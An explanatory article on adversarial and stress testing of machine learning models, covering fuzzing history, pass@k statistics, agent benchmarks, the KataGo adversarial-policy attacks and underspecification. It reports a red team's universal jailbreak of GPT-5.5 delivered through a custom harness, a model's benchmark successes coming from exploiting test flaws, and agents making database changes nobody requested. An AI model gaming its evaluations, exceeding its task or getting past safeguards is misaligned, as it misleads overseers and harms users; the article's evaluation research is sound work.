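# Adversarial and stress testing of machine learning models for robustness and for performance

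## What does it mean to stress-test a machine learning model?

A stress test deliberately takes a machine learning model outside ordinary conditions. Some testers measure robustness, meaning how well performance holds up across a stated set of difficult conditions. Others measure peak performance, meaning the best result a model can produce within a stated budget when testers choose its setup to help it. In both cases, there are too many possible inputs and setups to try them all, so testers have to search. A search that stops early can miss failures, which makes the model look more robust than it is, or miss good setups, which makes it look less capable than it is.

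### Training, test sets and accuracy

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. For example, a car might use a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to recognise road signs in images from its camera. The classifier's developers gather thousands of photographs, and people label each one with the correct sign, such as "stop", "yield" or "speed limit 50". NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, divides the rest of the process into a training stage and a deployment stage. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to reduce a loss function, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels. In deployment, the model receives new, unlabelled photographs, and the car acts on its outputs.

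Before deployment, the developers test the model on a held-out test set of photographs that were not used in training. They exclude the training photographs because the model may have memorised them. If the model correctly labels 1,940 of 2,000 test photographs, its accuracy is 97%. Researchers call this clean accuracy when they want to make clear that nobody has altered the inputs. The test set becomes a benchmark if other teams use the same photographs and scoring rule to compare their own models.

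The 97% is an average, so it can hide failures on particular kinds of photographs. If 60 of the 2,000 photographs show stop signs, a model that missed every stop sign and nothing else would still score 97%. Using the figure to predict later performance also assumes that the test photographs and those the car will take later come from the same statistical distribution, which means roughly that the same process produced both. If the developers took all their pictures on dry summer days, the figure describes performance on dry summer days. Researchers call a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives later a distribution shift. A held-out set drawn from the same summer photographs cannot reveal one.

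### Robustness before machine learning

Ordinary software has had the same problem. *Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components* (Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek, 1998) gives the example of Ariane 5 flight 501, which ended in the loss of the rocket. A root cause was that engineers had reused navigation software from Ariane 4 that could not handle the new rocket's different flight conditions.

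The ISO/IEC/IEEE (2017) vocabulary for software engineering defines robustness as the degree to which a system still functions correctly when its inputs are invalid or its environment is stressful. Ladkin (2020), in *Robustness of software*, dates this wording to at least 1990 and draws attention to the word "degree". On this definition, it makes more sense to ask how robust a system is than whether it is robust. Ladkin also distinguishes invalid input from mistaken input. If a nurse measures a temperature of 38°C and types 36, the entry is mistaken but valid, because living patients do have temperatures of 36°C. A value of −30 is invalid, and a program can catch it with a simple range check.

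Fuzzing, the best-known way of producing invalid input, began when a computer scientist was working from home over a telephone line during a storm. The rain put stray characters on the line, which crashed standard programs. The scientist and two others then wrote fuzz, a program that generates streams of random characters. *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989) describes how they fed its output to 88 utilities on seven versions of the UNIX operating system. On the six versions where they tested a wide range of utilities, between 24.5% and 33.3% of them crashed or hung. The utilities included editors, mail programs and compilers in daily use, and some of the systems had been through commercial product testing.

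Fault injection targets a different part of the system. The tester deliberately causes a fault and watches the response. In *Fuzz Revisited* (1995), Miller, Koski and colleagues simulated a memory shortage and crashed almost half the programs they tested in this way. The choice of fault affects what a tester learns. Johansson, Suri and Murphy compared three kinds of fault at the boundary between an operating system and its device drivers. Flipping individual bits took the most time and gave the most detailed results, while fuzzing was easier to set up but less precise.

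Ballista, a project by Kropp and his colleagues, combined these ideas, and its design shows how much a robustness figure depends on the tester's choices. It tested up to 233 functions on each of ten operating systems by calling each function with awkward values. These values came from a hand-made list for each data type. The list for integers, for example, included 0, 1, −1 and the largest number the machine can hold. The file-reading function takes three arguments, for which the lists had 13, 15 and 16 values, and Ballista ran all 13 × 15 × 16 = 3,120 combinations. Depending on the system, between 42% and 63% of the functions failed at least one test. The average failure rate per function ranged from about 10% on the best system to about 23% on the worst.

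Kropp and colleagues caution that those rates are probabilities of failure for someone who picks values at random from Ballista's own list, and do not predict how often the software fails in normal use. The list was based on programmers' experience of what tends to break. For seven functions the combinations exceeded 5,000, so the team tested a sample, and a comparison with exhaustive testing showed failure rates within one percentage point. This is good evidence that testing a sample can stand in for testing the whole list, but it doesn't apply to values missing from the list.

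Computing had also long used "stress test" for both of the aims described at the start. The definition in ISO/IEC/IEEE covers tests under a load above the specified capacity, or with fewer resources than the specified minimum. One such test of a web server can show both where it breaks and how many visitors it can serve. IEEE's *Stress Test*, a topic page for engineers, lists capacity planning for cloud systems alongside the discovery of failure modes. For aircraft electronics, IEC (2024), the international standards body for electrical technology, has published guidance on tests beyond the specified limits. Engineers use these tests to find built-in deficiencies and to determine how much operating margin the equipment has.

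### What changes when the program has learned its behaviour

Ballista and fuzz could test so many programs with so little effort because they checked only whether a program crashed or hung. According to *Robustness testing*, an online guide to the field, this kind of test doesn't need an oracle, a means of telling right outputs from wrong ones. Kropp and colleagues' scale of failures included a category called Silent, for a function that should have reported an error but returned as if nothing were wrong. Ballista could not detect Silent failures, because that would have required detailed knowledge of what each function was supposed to do.

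Nearly every failure that matters in a learned model is of roughly this kind. When the road-sign classifier labels a stop sign "speed limit 50", the program still runs normally, turning a grid of pixels into a label, so a test that checks only for crashes and hangs would not detect the error.

So the tester needs to know the right answer, and this is where a learned model is hardest to test. Ladkin says that the proper engineering way to tell correct behaviour from incorrect is to use an exact specification. Nobody has one for stop signs. If the developers could have written down which arrangements of pixels show a stop sign, they would have had little need to train a model. They have labels instead, each of which gives the right answer for a single photograph. Once a tester alters a photograph, someone has to decide whether the old label still holds. It surely does if the change is a small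 sticker on the sign, but if snow covers the whole face, there may be no right answer. This is one reason researchers usually limit the size or kind of a perturbation, their word for a change made to an input. If the change is small enough, they can reuse the old label without having anyone check it.

The distinction between invalid and mistaken input is also less useful for machine learning models than for conventional software. A range check catches a body temperature of −30, but it passes a photograph of a sign in fog, because the photograph is valid and every pixel value is in range. Ladkin argues that software, unlike the computer it runs on, is indifferent to its environment, since two and three make five however hot the room is. This is true of the arithmetic inside a classifier, but the fog still reaches the classifier through the pixels in its input.

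Image models also have far too many possible inputs to test them all. For most functions, Ballista could run every combination on its list in under a minute. A colour picture of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, each with 256 possible levels, so there are 256 to the power 3,072, or about 10 to the power 7,398, possible pictures. Almost all of them look like static, and no one has a simple way to list the ones that look like road signs.

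A classifier normally gives the same label to the same picture, but a language model usually picks each piece of its text partly at random, so the same prompt can yield a right answer on one run and a wrong answer on another. Kropp and colleagues found that almost every failure they checked recurred when they ran the test case again. Testers of language models often have to run the same case many times and report how often the model fails.

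### One road sign, several tests

The ordinary benchmark tests the classifier on the 2,000 held-out photographs, where it scores 97%. For a stress test without an adversary, the testers might photograph signs at dusk, in snow and through a dirty lens, or add artificial fog in steps until accuracy collapses. They pick these conditions because drivers will meet them, and they can decide on the whole list before running the model on any of the pictures.

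In an adversarial test, a person or a program searches for inputs that make the model fail, using the result of each attempt to choose the next. The tester might put a sticker on a stop sign, check the model's output, move the sticker, and keep whatever changes bring the prediction closer to "speed limit 50". NIST calls an input altered in this way, close to the original but with a different prediction, an adversarial example, and it calls the attack that produces it evasion. The well-known cases it lists include stop signs that classifiers labeled as speed limit signs and people in glasses whom a security system misidentified.

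Red teaming is adversarial testing in which a group of people plays the opponent and chooses how to attack. Instead of using stickers, a red team might tamper with the camera feed or slip mislabelled photographs into the training data. Many people use the term more loosely, for almost any attempt to make a language model misbehave, so it helps to check what a given "red team" did.

A splash of mud or a well-placed sticker on a road sign can cause a classifier to give the same wrong label. NIST treats the two separately, and its account of attacks excludes failures outside adversarial use, such as plain inaccuracy. The separation makes sense because an attacker can search for an input that causes a failure. If only one patch position in a million fools the classifier, mud is very unlikely to land there, but someone who can test positions on a copy of the model may find it in an afternoon.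 Good performance in snow is therefore little evidence that the model will withstand deliberate tampering.

### What the attacker knows, may change and can spend

An adversarial test needs what security researchers call a threat model, a statement of what an attacker knows, what they may change and what resources they have. Without one, a claim that a model "withstood attack" has no definite meaning, since any model fails against an attacker with no limits.

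NIST sorts attacks on predictive models by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker may want to make the system unavailable, make it give wrong outputs, or extract private information from it. Capabilities include control over some of the training data, control over the inputs at deployment, and query access, the ability to submit inputs and see the predictions. An attacker with full knowledge of the system mounts a white-box attack, while one who sees only the answers to queries mounts a black-box attack.

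In one possible threat model for the road sign, the attacker wants the classifier to label stop signs as speed limit signs. She can put up to two stickers, each no bigger than a playing card, on the face of the sign, but she cannot touch the camera or the training data. She does not know the model's parameters, but she can submit 10,000 photographs to a copy of the model and see the labels. Changing any of these terms changes the test. An attacker who fails with 10,000 queries might succeed with a million, and one who knows the parameters could calculate promising stickers instead of guessing.

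A precise threat model can still describe an attack that an attacker would have little reason to use. A vandal who wants cars to drive through a junction without stopping could simply unbolt the sign. The sticker test is still useful because a road crew would find a slightly defaced sign harder to notice than a missing one. But testers should be able to explain why an attacker would choose the method they are testing.

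### From first conditions to retest

Stress testing tends to run in a loop, and Miller and colleagues carried out most of its steps in 1989. They built the generator, ran the utilities on its output, picked out the inputs that caused crashes, and traced each crash to a programming mistake. They also saved those inputs and let the user set the seed of the random number generator, so that anyone could repeat a failure.

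Testers of the sign classifier would first choose the conditions, here stickers under the threat model above. They would then search within those conditions and score the results, having decided beforehand what counts as a failure (any wrong label, or only "speed limit") and how many signs to include. Diagnosing a failure is harder than it was for the UNIX utilities, where a programmer could find and fix the faulty line of code, because a classifier's mistake is spread over a very large number of parameters. The testers can instead move the sticker, change its colour or photograph the sign from further away, and see which change restores the right label. If colour matters and position does not, they have learned something about what the model relies on.

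The developers then change the model, perhaps by adding stickered signs to the training data, and the testers test it again. Rerunning the old failures takes little effort and is worth doing, but it mostly shows whether the model now classifies those particular pictures correctly. The testers also need to try signs and stickers that were not used in the repair, and to search again for sticker positions that fool the model, since these may differ from the ones that fooled the old version.

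## How does testing for robustness differ from testing for peak performance?

Robustness and peak performance have formulas of the same form, except that one takes a minimum and the other a maximum. If s is the model's score on a task, between 0 and 1:

- robustness = the average, over tasks, of the minimum of s across the allowed difficult conditions
- peak performance = the average, over tasks, of the maximum of s across the allowed helpful setups

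For the road-sign classifier, each photograph is a task, and the conditions might be all the ways of placing two small stickers on the sign. The classifier scores 1 on a photograph only if it labels the sign correctly under every placement. For a language model that fixes software bugs, each bug is a task, and the setups might be all the combinations of prompts, tools and computing time that cost less than $10 per bug. The model scores 1 on a bug if at least one setup produces a working fix.

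Both measures depend heavily on what the tester is allowed to do. The threat model sets the limits for robustness, and a stated budget sets them for peak performance, since with unlimited help the prompt could contain the finished fix.

### Why an incomplete search errs in opposite directions

Robustness testers report the lowest score across the conditions they tried, while peak-performance testers report the highest score across the setups they tried. Trying more conditions can only lower the first figure, and trying more setups can only raise the second. An incomplete search can therefore overstate robustness or understate peak performance, but not the reverse. Suppose a sticker has ten possible positions and only the ninth fools the classifier. A tester who stops after eight will wrongly report that the classifier withstands the sticker. Similarly, if a developer has ten prompts and only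 the ninth produces a working fix, a developer who stops after eight will wrongly report that the model can't fix the bug.

Testers make a similar error when they look for one condition that is bad for all the tasks together. Suppose fog makes the classifier misread half of the signs and dusk makes it misread the other half. Its accuracy is 50% in each condition, but its robustness across the two is zero because it reads no sign correctly in both. Similarly, using the best single setup for a whole benchmark can give much worse results than choosing the best setup for each task separately.

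These rules assume that every score is correct, and chance can push the errors the other way. If a model solves each of 100 tasks with probability 0.6 whatever the prompt, and a tester tries 20 prompts once each, the highest score will typically be about 69%, although no prompt is better than another. The tester can correct for this by running the winning prompt again on new tasks. Faulty scoring can also inflate a peak. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example from METR, an organisation that estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured in human working time. METR's first estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and without those the estimate was about 6 hours.

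### Repeated attempts: pass@k and pass^k

A language model's result can change from one run to the next, so testers can also look for the best and worst of several attempts in an unchanged setup. For one task, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If success scores 1 and failure 0, pass@k is the expected maximum of k attempts and pass^k is the expected minimum. When the model solves the task with probability p on each independent attempt:

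- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

For a whole benchmark, testers average these values over the tasks. They don't know p, so they run each task n times and count the successes, c. Writing choose(n, k) for the number of ways to pick k runs out of n, the standard estimators are:

- pass@k: 1 − choose(n − c, k) / choose(n, k)
- pass^k: choose(c, k) / choose(n, k)

The fraction in the first formula is the share of groups of k runs with no successes, and the fraction in the second is the share with only successes. For example, 20 runs with 15 successes form 15,504 different groups of five. One of those groups consists entirely of failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 99.99%. Another 3,003 groups consist entirely of successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 19.4%.

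Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, credit the first estimator to Chen and colleagues and the second to Yao and colleagues, who introduced pass^k with the τ-bench benchmark. Some testers instead substitute the observed success rate for p in p^k, which in this example gives 0.75^5, or 23.7%. Milletarì and Kundu show that this method gives estimates that are too high on average. Because the curve p^k bends upwards, overestimating p raises the result more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

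A single average is not enough, because models that behave differently can have the same one. Suppose Model A succeeds with probability 0.6 on every task, while Model B always solves 60% of the tasks and never solves the rest. Both have an expected average of 60%.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 60% | 60% |
| pass@5 | 99.0% | 60% |
| pass^5 | 7.8% | 60% |
| pass@20 | over 99.99% | 60% |
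| pass^20 | 0.004% | 60% |

Someone who wants a mathematical proof and has a program to check it should prefer model A, because one good attempt in twenty is enough. A company that wants a model to process refunds unattended would be better off with model B, provided it first runs each task once to find out which ones B can do. The table also shows why the chance of success in 20 attempts should be calculated for each task and then averaged. Putting the overall 60% into 1 − (1 − p)^20 would give nearly 100% for both models, which is badly wrong for B.

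Testers need repeated runs to measure even pass@1 precisely. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, had three models attempt the 500 software repairs in the widely used benchmark SWE-Bench-Verified. They ran each of twelve configurations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within a single configuration, scores varied between runs by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores varied even at temperature 0, a setting at which a model should always choose the most likely next piece of text, because rounding and the way servers group requests still change the calculations slightly. A reported gain of two or three points from a single run could easily be luck.

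More runs can't replace more tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated a benchmark of 20 tasks with 20 runs each. The average score was 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 points for estimating the average across the wider population of tasks. Wrongly treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks shrank the standard error to 2.5 points. Repeating the same 20 tasks makes the estimate for those tasks more precise, without providing information about tasks the benchmark left out.

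### Reliable models and lucky ones

Real models fall between A and B, and Thinkingbox, a benchmark of office work, shows how much they can differ. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) wrote 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance and two kinds of internal company support. The model talks to a simulated customer or employee, looks up records, follows a written policy and changes a database, for example to move a booking or grant access to an application. A program compares the final database with the correct one, and any wrong, missing or extra change counts as a failure. In 30 tasks, a second model also checks the final reply. Li and colleagues ran each of the 18 models 20 times on every task.

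| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Tasks failed in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 47.53% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 30.62% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 46.89% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 17.60% | 68 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 89.35% | 10.93% | 38 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.09% | 56.21% | 15.53% | 70 | 222 |

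The success rates of GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 on a single attempt are only a point apart. On pass@20, Kimi-K3 ranks first of all 18 models and GPT-6 Astra eleventh, but on pass^20, GPT-6 Astra ranks second and Kimi-K3 sixth. GPT-6 Astra resembles model B, with the same result in all 20 runs on 378 of the 507 tasks, compared with only 99 for Kimi-K3. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in under a third of its attempts, yet it passed all 20 runs on slightly more tasks than Kimi-K3 did.

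For the pass^20 column, Li and colleagues used the shortcut, which overestimates the score. Kimi-K3 passed all 20 runs on 68 tasks, or 13.4% of the total, but the column lists 17.6%. The team chose the shortcut because the unbiased estimator is a strict count that gives zero for any task with even one failure in 20 runs, and so barely separates the weaker models. The figure for Claude Opus 5 equals 241 divided by 507, so it seems to come from the strict count. The strict count leaves the top two places unchanged.

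A high pass@20 is also less useful in an office than it sounds. Li and colleagues reset the database before every attempt, which a company can't do after a model has cancelled the wrong booking. Someone would have to recognise the successful attempt, too. In an analysis of about 80,000 failed runs, 81% ended normally after the model used a tool that changes records, so a supervisor who looked only for those signs would have accepted them. In 43% of the failures, the program found changes that nobody had asked for.

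Pass@20 also doesn't fully measure peak performance, because it covers only 20 tries in one setup. Most of the models ran at medium reasoning effort, with each response capped at 4,096 tokens (pieces of text). With a setup tailored to it, a model might have solved tasks that it failed in all 20 runs.

### Chance is only one kind of stress

Bjarnason and colleagues describe pass@k as an optimistic bound on a model's abilities and pass^k as a pessimistic one. These bounds hold only while conditions stay the same. An ordinary image classifier doesn't vary between runs, so its pass^20 equals its clean accuracy, and 20 perfect runs on images taken in sunshine don't measure how well it handles fog. Agents are models that use tools to work through tasks in several steps. For them, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) likewise distinguishes consistency, meaning similar behaviour across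 runs under identical conditions, from robustness when conditions change.

The simulated user in Thinkingbox phrases its follow-up messages differently from run to run, which varies the conditions a little. But the user always cooperates, never misremembers a detail and never changes its mind, so even 20 successes out of 20 would not show how a model handles a confused or angry customer.

To see how a model copes with worse conditions, a tester has to create them deliberately. In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models practical tasks that depended on calls to simulated online services. They made each call fail with a probability of 0, 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6, either by returning one of two common error messages or by delaying the response by two to four seconds. As the failure rate rose, pass@3 (the share of tasks a model completed at least once in three attempts) hardly changed,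 while pass^3 (the share it completed on all three) fell by up to 24 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 held up best, but its pass^3 still dropped from about 71% to 56.5%.

Ye and colleagues could also distinguish models that performed similarly without injected errors. When every service worked, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5 Turbo had pass^3 scores of 55.9% and 57.1%. Under the injected errors, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell nearly twice as much as GLM-5 Turbo's. Running the test more times without injected errors would not have predicted this difference.

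### Which claim is the test meant to support?

A setup that suits one test can spoil another because the tests have different aims. OpenAI divides the claims that evaluators make into three types and recommends a different harness for each. The harness is everything around the model that lets it carry out a task, including its prompts, tools, memory and control program.

| Claim | Example | Suitable harness |
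|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model can complete tasks of this type | The strongest setup, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use |
| Safeguard performance | The protections withstand this type of attack | A setup that draws out the strongest credible attack by the relevant adversary |
| Comparison | Model X outperforms model Y | The same tasks, scoring and budget for both, with a shared harness or a standard set of harnesses chosen in advance |

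When testers are measuring what a model can do, a poor harness causes measurement error. If the harness discards the model's notes halfway through a long task, testers may conclude that the model can't do something it would have managed with better notes. OpenAI adds that when a score is still rising at the largest budget tested, evaluators should report it as a lower bound. The true maximum may be higher because the search for it was incomplete.

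Comparing models on a shared harness ensures that a difference in scores comes from the models. However, the harness may suit one model better, so the scores can understate what each could do with a harness of its own. OpenAI says building a harness for every combination of task and system would be the ideal way to draw out the best performance, but considers this impractical for now. The Thinkingbox results come from a shared harness. They support the claim that Claude Opus 5 was more consistent than Kimi-K3 in that sandbox, but give only a lower bound on what either model can achieve.

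OpenAI has an interest in how outsiders test its products, and it asks capability evaluators to run its models at least once through Codex, its own coding agent. The division into three claims doesn't depend on that request. The division also explains many disagreements where one party quotes a best result and the other quotes a standardised one.

Safeguard tests measure both robustness and peak performance. A safeguard is a protection such as a filter, a monitor or a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. If an attack succeeds with probability q, the safeguard holds with probability 1 − q. The safeguard's robustness is the minimum of 1 − q over all allowed attacks, which equals 1 minus the maximum of q. That maximum is the attacker's peak performance. Testers must therefore find out how well the attacker can do, and anything that holds the attacker back makes the safeguard look more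 robust.

When the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, its expert red team found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that gets past the safeguards on many different requests. It worked on all the malicious cyber requests that OpenAI had supplied. The team then used Codex to build a custom harness that inserted the pattern into each conversation and kept it in place from turn to turn. Typing individual prompts into a chat window could have shown at most that GPT-5.5 resists simple prompting. OpenAI warns that a test can also exaggerate the danger if it gives the attacker far more resources than any real attacker would have.

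### A superhuman Go program with simple losing positions

The board game Go is a good place to check whether a very capable model can still have a bad worst case, because playing Go well already means coping with an opponent who wants you to lose. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when the research began, learned mainly by playing against itself. Before each move it searches through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. With 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

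Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, to beat the Go program KataGo. Their threat model allowed the adversary to make only legal moves and to run KataGo's neural network on any position, but not to read the network's parameters. The adversary played repeatedly against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win. It learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

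The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a rule about when KataGo could pass, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. They trained a second adversary against KataGo with this rule, and it won by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing it. Against KataGo without the passing rule, the second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on good home hardware.

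Wang and colleagues had to rule out that their adversary was simply a better Go player than KataGo. Training it took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The adversary loses to human amateurs, while KataGo beats professionals, so the adversary must be winning by exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of a game, often until one move before it lost a ring of its stones. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help.

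In the terms used above, each opponent's strategy is a condition. KataGo's average performance against ordinary opponents is superhuman, but its minimum is close to zero. People had used KataGo since 2019, yet Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the weakness before. They also tried several simple hand-written attacks on the repaired program. None worked well, so a tester who had tried only those would have had good reason to call the program robust.

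KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games, initially 0.08%, from positions where an opponent was setting up the ring trick. The old adversary's win rate then fell steadily, to 0 out of 50 games against one later version at only 32 visits. After further training against the new networks, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then studied three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was the developer's, which by then had run for much longer. For the second, they ran nine rounds of training, each time training KataGo against the latest adversary and then the adversary against the improved KataGo. The third tested a suspicion that the fault lay in KataGo's type of network, which analyses the board through small neighbourhoods and might lose track of a long ring. For this, they trained a new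 program built around a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They then trained adversaries against each finished defence.

| Defended program | New adversary's win rate | Visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 network | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2024 network | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

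All four adversaries used some version of the ring trick. Another adversary, trained against the December 2023 network, found a new weakness: KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, which later puts it at a disadvantage. This adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits.

The defences did make attacks harder. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, the first adversary in the table won only 27% of games when the December 2023 network searched 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also trained a fresh adversary against the nine-round program with less than 5% of that program's training computation. This adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes few resources, and that the difficulty is defending against attackers who adapt. Wang and colleagues concede that Go programs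 may be unusually vulnerable, so the win rates don't carry over to other systems. But in other systems too, superhuman average performance doesn't guarantee good worst-case performance.

The nine rounds also show that stopping the search for an attack too soon can make a model look robust. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the versions of KataGo they were meant to beat. The adversary from round nine, which had trained for longer, beat all three versions, even when they searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues concluded that these versions were no more robust than the final one, and that the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training.

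## What failures appear when test data are made harder or different?

The adversary that beat KataGo needed long training to find the program's weakness. Many other failures appear without any search, as soon as testers use data that differ from the training data in ordinary ways, such as photographs from a new camera or arithmetic problems with new numbers. These tests involve no attacker and often resemble what a deployed model will encounter in normal use. Their main risk is that testers who change an input may also change the correct answer without noticing.

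### Models with equal scores that behave differently

Suppose the developers of the road-sign classifier train it twice and change only the random seed, which sets random details such as the parameters' starting values. Both copies score 97% on the held-out photographs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that such copies can still behave quite differently on other data. They call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. Because the held-out score doesn't distinguish these models, which one the developers get depends on chance.

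They illustrate this with a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. If the growth rate is 0.2 per day, β = 0.3 with D = 10 fits the counts, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. But with the first pair, about 30% of the population will have the disease at the peak, and with the second, less than 5% will.

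To look for the same effect in image models, D'Amour and colleagues trained a standard classifier, ResNet-50, 50 times on the labelled photographs of ImageNet, changing only the seed. They also did 30 runs of further ImageNet training on BiT, a larger model already trained on another huge image collection. They tested every copy on artificially damaged pictures and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy across copies, with the standard deviation in brackets, in percentage points.

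| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Strong pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Strong change of contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Strong change of brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Every copy did worse on the harder pictures, but the evidence for underspecification is the differences between copies. The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied over 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures was a poor predictor of its accuracy on damaged ones. Accuracy varied little on ObjectNet, yet pairs of ResNet-50 copies gave different labels to 51% of its pictures, compared with 25% of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. Some of this disagreement is unsurprising, since two copies that are usually wrong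 can choose different wrong labels.

The effect also occurs outside neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict pressure inside the eye from a person's genes. All performed similarly on British participants, but a model's rank on those participants was only weakly correlated (0.135) with its rank on other participants.

Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem of training data that favour the wrong behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks did predict cancer in that data, so retraining with a new seed would probably produce another model that relied on them. When a training process is underspecified, however, some of the models trained with different seeds may already behave well, and the developers need a further test to find them.

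### Subgroups, new sources and matched pairs

A stratified test splits an ordinary test set by some feature and compares the results across groups. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that recognises skin conditions and scored each copy separately on each skin type. Accuracy within some skin types varied more between copies than overall accuracy did, so some copies would have looked fairer than others even though all were trained the same way. Small groups make such results hard to interpret. Shuffling the group labels at random produced as much variation 29% of the time for one skin type with 437 cases, and 3% of the time for another with 798. The second result is suggestive but not strong evidence, since the team checked four groups.

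A shifted test uses data from a different distribution, such as data collected with another instrument. The same team trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They tested the copies on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Performance varied more between copies on these images than on the ordinary test set, and the smaller number of images did not easily explain the difference. A clinic with a new camera therefore can't rely on the ordinary test score, or on how well another copy of the model worked with that camera.

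A contrastive test compares a model's outputs on inputs that differ in one chosen respect. D'Amour and colleagues ran such a test on BERT, a language model that developers adapt to particular tasks. They trained BERT from scratch five times and adapted each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The resulting 100 models agreed with human judgements about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The team then measured how much closer each model rated "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. This difference correlated with the actual share of women in each profession weakly in some models (0.3) and strongly in others (0.7). The more accurate models were not much more likely to rely on gender, so developers could choose a model that relied on it less without losing much accuracy.

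These results limit what a single stress test can establish about a design. If one copy of ResNet-50 does well on pixelated pictures, another may not, so a claim about ResNet-50 in general requires testing several retrained copies. A developer who retrains a deployed model also has to repeat the stress tests.

### Measuring damage in steps with ImageNet-C

The damaged pictures in the table come from ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) describe in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They made it by applying 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet photographs, including grainy noise, several kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog, pixelation and JPEG compression. Each corruption has five levels of severity, which gives 75 altered versions of the test set. Where possible, the program also varies the damage within a level, so that each picture gets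 a different fog pattern, for example.

Fog usually hides more of an object than a change in brightness does, so raw error rates for the two are hard to compare. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network that serves as a yardstick. For each corruption, they compute two ratios:

- corruption error = the sum of the model's error rates at the five severities / the same sum for AlexNet
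- relative corruption error = the sum of the model's rises in error above its error on clean pictures / the same sum for AlexNet

The mean corruption error is the average of the first ratio over the 15 corruptions, usually written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower scores are better.

The two ratios can lead to different conclusions. Suppose AlexNet gets 40% of clean pictures and 80% of foggy ones wrong, while a newer network gets 20% and 60% wrong. The newer network's corruption error is 60/80, or 75%, so it looks more robust. But fog adds 40 points to both error rates, so its relative corruption error is 40/40, or 100%. The real results were roughly similar. ResNet-50's mean corruption error was 76.7%, but relative corruption robustness had hardly changed between AlexNet and the ResNet family. Most of the improvement on damaged pictures came from better recognition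 in general. These networks date from 2019 or earlier, and BiT's scores in the table show the improvement in larger models since then.

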